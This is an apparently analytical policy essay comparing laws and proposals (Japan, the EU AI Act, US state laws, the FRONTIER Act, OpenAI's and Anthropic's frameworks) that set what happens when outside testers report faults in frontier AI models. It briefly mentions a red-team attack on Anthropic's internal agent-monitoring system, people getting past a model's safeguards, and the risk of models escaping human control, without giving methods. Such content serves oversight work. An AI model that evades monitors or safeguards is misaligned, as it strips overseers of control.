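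Under the proposal, the lab would also make a senior employee responsible for the findings after publication, publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted and report its progress. Testers would take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if nobody else dealt with them. Unlike ordinary secrecy, this would bring confidential findings to people with some power over the company.

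The first embedded assessments were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

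Restricted access can limit a report even if nothing is redacted, because a tester with complete freedom to publish may still not have seen the records that matter. *Embedded Assessments* proposes that a lab should give its reasons whenever it refuses a request for information. If testers published those refusals, readers could see which questions the lab had kept the testers from answering.

### The developers that disclosure barely reaches

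Public safety results cover some developers far better than others. In one count of 857 Chinese model releases, only 31, or 3.6 percent, had a matching published safety result. Developers may have tested some of the other 826 privately or published results for a closely related version. But someone choosing one of those models would usually find no published safety result for that release.

Secrecy about unreleased models can't explain the whole gap, because many Chinese models are open and outsiders can test them without permission. But testers have limited time, and each new release can make their last report out of date. They may also pay more attention to the best-known models.

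The American framework won't fill this gap because it excludes open models, according to people briefed on it. The government may have little to gain from confidentially reviewing a model that anyone will soon be able to examine. But an open model's faults are harder to repair after release, since the developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. Published findings may help those people protect themselves.

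When outside testing is uneven, published findings can make the more open lab look worse. Suppose one lab invites five outside teams to test its model and one team publishes a serious fault, while a rival lab invites nobody. A buyer who searches for safety problems will find one report about the first lab and none about the rival, and may reasonably but wrongly choose the rival. Labs that notice this will have less reason to let testers in.

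Testers could reduce the problem by publishing a list of the models they asked to test and noting which developers refused or didn't answer. The NTSB does something similar when it closes a recommendation with the rating "no response received". Such a list would reveal no dangerous details or trade secrets, and it would give buyers a reason to ask those developers for their results.

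## How much force do current laws and proposals give to findings?

If a tester publishes a finding that names a lab and recommends a fix, and the lab refuses, what happens next depends on the law, and in most places very little does. This table lists seven laws and proposals roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What follows if the lab refuses the fix |
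|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | In force | The government can advise the lab again or name it |
| White House accord with AI companies | Signed, but non-binding | Nothing follows in law |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | The lab can launch, but must publish the finding and its response |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | California's is in force; the others start in January 2027 | The state can fine the lab if it broke its own framework or a reporting rule |
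| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill, since revised | The lab must answer within 14 days; the government can block a model only if catastrophe is imminent |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | An agency can seek a fine or a block on stated grounds |
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand a fix, restrict the model and fine the company |

### Advice without penalties

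Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Article 16 requires the government to study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and to give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty if they don't. The Act doesn't mention publicly naming companies, though Japanese officials have said they could do so in serious cases.

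An early test of this approach came in January 2026, when Japan's Cabinet Office asked X Corp. to stop Grok from producing sexualised images. xAI had begun blocking users' requests for such images on X about a week earlier, so the Cabinet Office's request can't explain the first fixes. Naming the company would have added little pressure, since the images were already news around the world.

The United States also has a voluntary arrangement. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting President Trump. It covers independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

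On 3 December, AI companies and the White House agreed that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor's description of the agreement as "nonbinding". The audits could produce useful findings, but a lab could reject them without breaking any law.

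### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026) reviewed each provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test each model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work, then recommend fixes, but it could "not ... approve or block deployments".

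Under OpenAI's blueprint, the lab would have to publish CAISI's findings and say how it had responded. This is close to comply-or-explain, but better because a government tester, rather than the company, would decide whether there was something to explain. The blueprint would also keep companies liable for severe harms, but Khan points out that it doesn't specify what standard of care a court should apply, or whether following the framework would help a company's defence.

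If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the lab could launch without penalty. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, CAISI has one team, and each evaluation takes 21 days. If three labs submitted models on the same day, CAISI would finish the evaluations on days 21, 42 and 63, so the second and third labs could launch before it had complete findings on their models to publish.

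Khan criticises this design because the rule is weakest when CAISI has the most testing to do. She suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or giving it a limited extension when it misses the deadline. But OpenAI's concern is reasonable, because without a deadline an underfunded agency could keep a safe model off the market for months by failing to test it.

### State fines for broken promises

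California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

None of these laws requires a lab to act on a finding merely because an outsider has published it. Liability depends on whether the lab has broken its own framework, so a state could fine it for exceeding a precise limit but probably not for ignoring a vague promise that it "may consider" a delay.

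A lab that ignored the finding but publicly claimed to have fixed the filter would take a bigger legal risk, because California also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. In the decision rule's invented figures, refusing a fix costs the lab $30 million less than making it, and a guaranteed $1 million fine would only reduce that gap to $29 million. Illinois's audits may matter more than its fines, because an auditor can discover a broken promise that nobody outside the lab would have noticed.

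### A duty to answer within 14 days

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a stronger proposal. Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July, and Democrat Lori Trahan was among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Its strictest rules cover developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would see the developer's unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions against catastrophe were adequate. The developer would then have to meet these deadlines.

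| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The verifier sends its report to the lab and the government at the same time |
| Day 14 | The lab tells the verifier what it has done, or intends to do, about each recommended fix |
| Day 21 | The verifier gives the lab a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| Day 30 | The lab sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report |

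A lab that missed its deadlines or misled the government could face fines of up to $1 million a day, but the bill doesn't expressly require the lab to carry out the fix. The lab could probably satisfy the bill's wording by answering on time that it intended to do nothing, much as the Energy Secretary can reject the nuclear safety board's advice.

The public might not see the lab's reply. The lab would have to publish the verifier's report, but not its own reply or the verifier's opinion of that reply, and the bill exempts much of the material sent to the government from freedom of information requests. OpenAI's blueprint is better in this respect because it would make the lab publish its reply.

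The bill gives verifiers a good reason to report weaknesses in writing. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had checked turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the lab had failed to make it. This should discourage verifiers from softening reports to please the companies that pay them, though it might also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of.

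Under the bill, the government could block a model only in an emergency. A verifier that concluded a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

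The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The lab would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. The lab could also demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

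There is a large gap between the duty to reply and the emergency order. If a verifier found that a model's safeguards were seriously inadequate but that no disaster was close, the lab could reply that it disagreed and keep selling the model.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an industry standards body that would be voluntary at first. While it remained voluntary, it would have less force than the bill, because a lab could ignore any finding it disliked.

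### Anthropic's conditions for blocking a model

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint came out, Anthropic published a plan that would let the government stop a dangerous model. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) describes one possible approach in which an agency could act in four situations:

- The lab hasn't completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
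- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The lab's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek a fine or stop the lab from releasing more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict a model already on sale.

The third condition would make a tester's lack of time or access grounds for action in itself. Without it, a lab that gives a tester six days and refuses to share the relevant records may get a milder report, a problem that affects many current tests.

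Under the fourth condition, an outside finding could give the agency legal grounds to act. In the running example, the agency could act only if the tester wrote that the filter's failure in 40 of 100 attempts created a significant risk of catastrophic harm, not if the tester reported the failure rate alone. Labs might therefore look for evaluators who were unlikely to write that the risk was significant. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random.

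Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could make it go to court for every remedy, or forbid it from acting on its own opinion of the risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach.

Anthropic would have to obey these rules, but it also has an interest in how lawmakers write them. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the company published the framework while it was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares to the public.

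In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard is much harder to meet than the "significant risk" standard in the June framework. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

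### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models than any of the American laws. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and test a model itself under Article 92, so it doesn't need the lab's permission. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a risk.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests have legal force. If a company refuses one, or won't give the Commission access for testing, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

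For a lab with the equivalent of $20 billion in turnover, a 3 percent fine would be $600 million. A 5 percent chance of that fine would close the $30 million gap in the decision rule.

These powers are still new, and the Commission can't treat every outside finding as proof of a violation. It might investigate because of a report from Britain's AISI, but it would still have to build its own legal case.

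### One finding under three systems

These systems would treat the toxic gas example differently. In that example, a tester finds that a model answers 40 of 100 disguised requests and recommends a new, stricter filter. The lab refuses because the filter would also block requests from safety officers at chemical plants.

In Japan, the government could investigate the case and advise the lab to reverse its decision. If the lab still refused, officials could name it publicly. A Japanese company about to sign a contract might then ask for the filter, but if no customer cared, the matter would probably end there.

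Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would find the fault before launch. The lab could still release the model on the planned date if it published the score and its explanation about safety officers. Buyers could compare that explanation with CAISI's advice. But if CAISI needed another two weeks and missed the deadline, the lab could launch before buyers had any official finding to read.

In the EU, the Commission could test the model and discuss the result with the lab. If the lab offered to install a better filter by 1 March, the Commission could make that promise binding. If the lab refused, the Commission could formally request the change and then fine the lab for not making it. But the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU before it can demand a specific reduction in risk on the basis of its own tests. One leaky filter on a fairly weak model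 might not meet that standard.

The EU process would also take time, and the lab could keep selling the model in the meantime, because the AI Act doesn't require labs to get approval before launching general-purpose models. The day after the lab refused, someone in Paris could therefore get the instructions as easily as someone in Tokyo. The European lab would risk much more serious consequences, but they might not come right away.

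### American bills that would go further

By December 2026, members of Congress were proposing to stop dangerous models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block models.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. A draft of the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would test models against official standards before the lab used them, even internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

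The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a lab's models improve. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

None of these had become law by 4 December. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be introduced again. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had already stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Two weeks earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that one draft would create a duty of care and a power to block models.

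The bills also differ on whether federal law should override state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July FRONTIER Act says the act's override was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before federal testing is ready, labs could face neither. The December proposals avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in place.

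### Why a government might stop short of a power to block

The best argument for leaving findings non-binding is that the tests are still unreliable. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. If a regulator wrongly blocks a safe model, the lab may lose weeks of sales, rather than the afternoon it would take to reply to a tester's mistaken criticism.

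As a hypothetical example, suppose labs launch 20 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and a test fails 90 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones. If failing the test blocked a launch, it would block an average of 1.8 dangerous models and 3.6 safe ones a year, so two-thirds of the blocked models would be safe.

The regulator could block only models that also failed a second test. If the two tests made independent errors, the share of blocked models that were safe would fall to about 31 percent. But the chance of missing a dangerous model would rise from 10 to 19 percent.

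A power to block launches could also make labs less cooperative. Engineers who now show AISI a weak safeguard and ask for help might wait for a lawyer if that conversation could stop a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed some of their most serious known faults through such informal exchanges. A legal right to access would partly solve the problem, but the tester would still depend on the lab's staff to explain how its systems work.

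The rules might also favor the companies they are supposed to control. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with the labs, and Khan argues that whoever defines a measure of danger decides what counts as dangerous. A large lab might support a test that its own models pass easily and a smaller rival can't afford. Khan suggests the labs could contribute expertise while the public body publishes its methods and makes the final decisions.

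Political misuse is a more immediate concern in the United States. The government imposed its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic after officials learned that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Officials may have been right to worry about the flaw, but the administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether it would have treated another lab the same way.

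Blocking a domestic model may also send customers elsewhere. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses. If those models have weaker safeguards, a block could leave some customers less safe.

### The case for a power to block

The main argument for going further is that publicity and lawsuits work too slowly for the worst risks. Khan accepts that OpenAI's combination of disclosure and liability could work for many harms. It is weakest for catastrophes, because making the lab pay damages afterwards can't undo a biological attack.

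A binding rule can also make it cheaper for each lab to fix a fault. In the decision rule, $40 million of the $50 million cost of a fix comes from losing ground to rivals. If a regulator required every lab to fix the same fault, that $40 million could fall towards zero. The fix would then cost about $10 million, so avoiding the $20 million cost of bad publicity would be enough to justify it.

The danger of political misuse is partly a reason to write a law, because the June order showed that the American government can already stop a model. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) pointed out that the country still had no clear answer to who should decide, what evidence they need or how the public would know the decision was justified.

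The July FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have had to give reasons, defend them at a hearing if the lab asked for one, and let the order expire unless there was new justification. A president could still have claimed to be acting on other grounds, but a lab would have had a much better chance of challenging an unfair order than Anthropic did in June.

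A power that applies only to public releases would miss some of the risk. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told Axios that people could misuse a model inside the company, or adversaries could obtain it, before its public release. She preferred regular assessments of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter. The July FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act both cover internal use, while OpenAI's mandatory evaluation comes before public release.

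Some faults are also harder to measure than others. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how likely a model is to escape human control, so blocking a launch over a single estimate would be hard to defend. It is easier to verify that a filter lets through usable instructions for making a toxic gas, because a second tester can repeat the requests and count how many the model answers. Lawmakers could start by letting regulators delay a launch over serious faults that two independent testers have reproduced, with the delay ending once the lab passes a retest.
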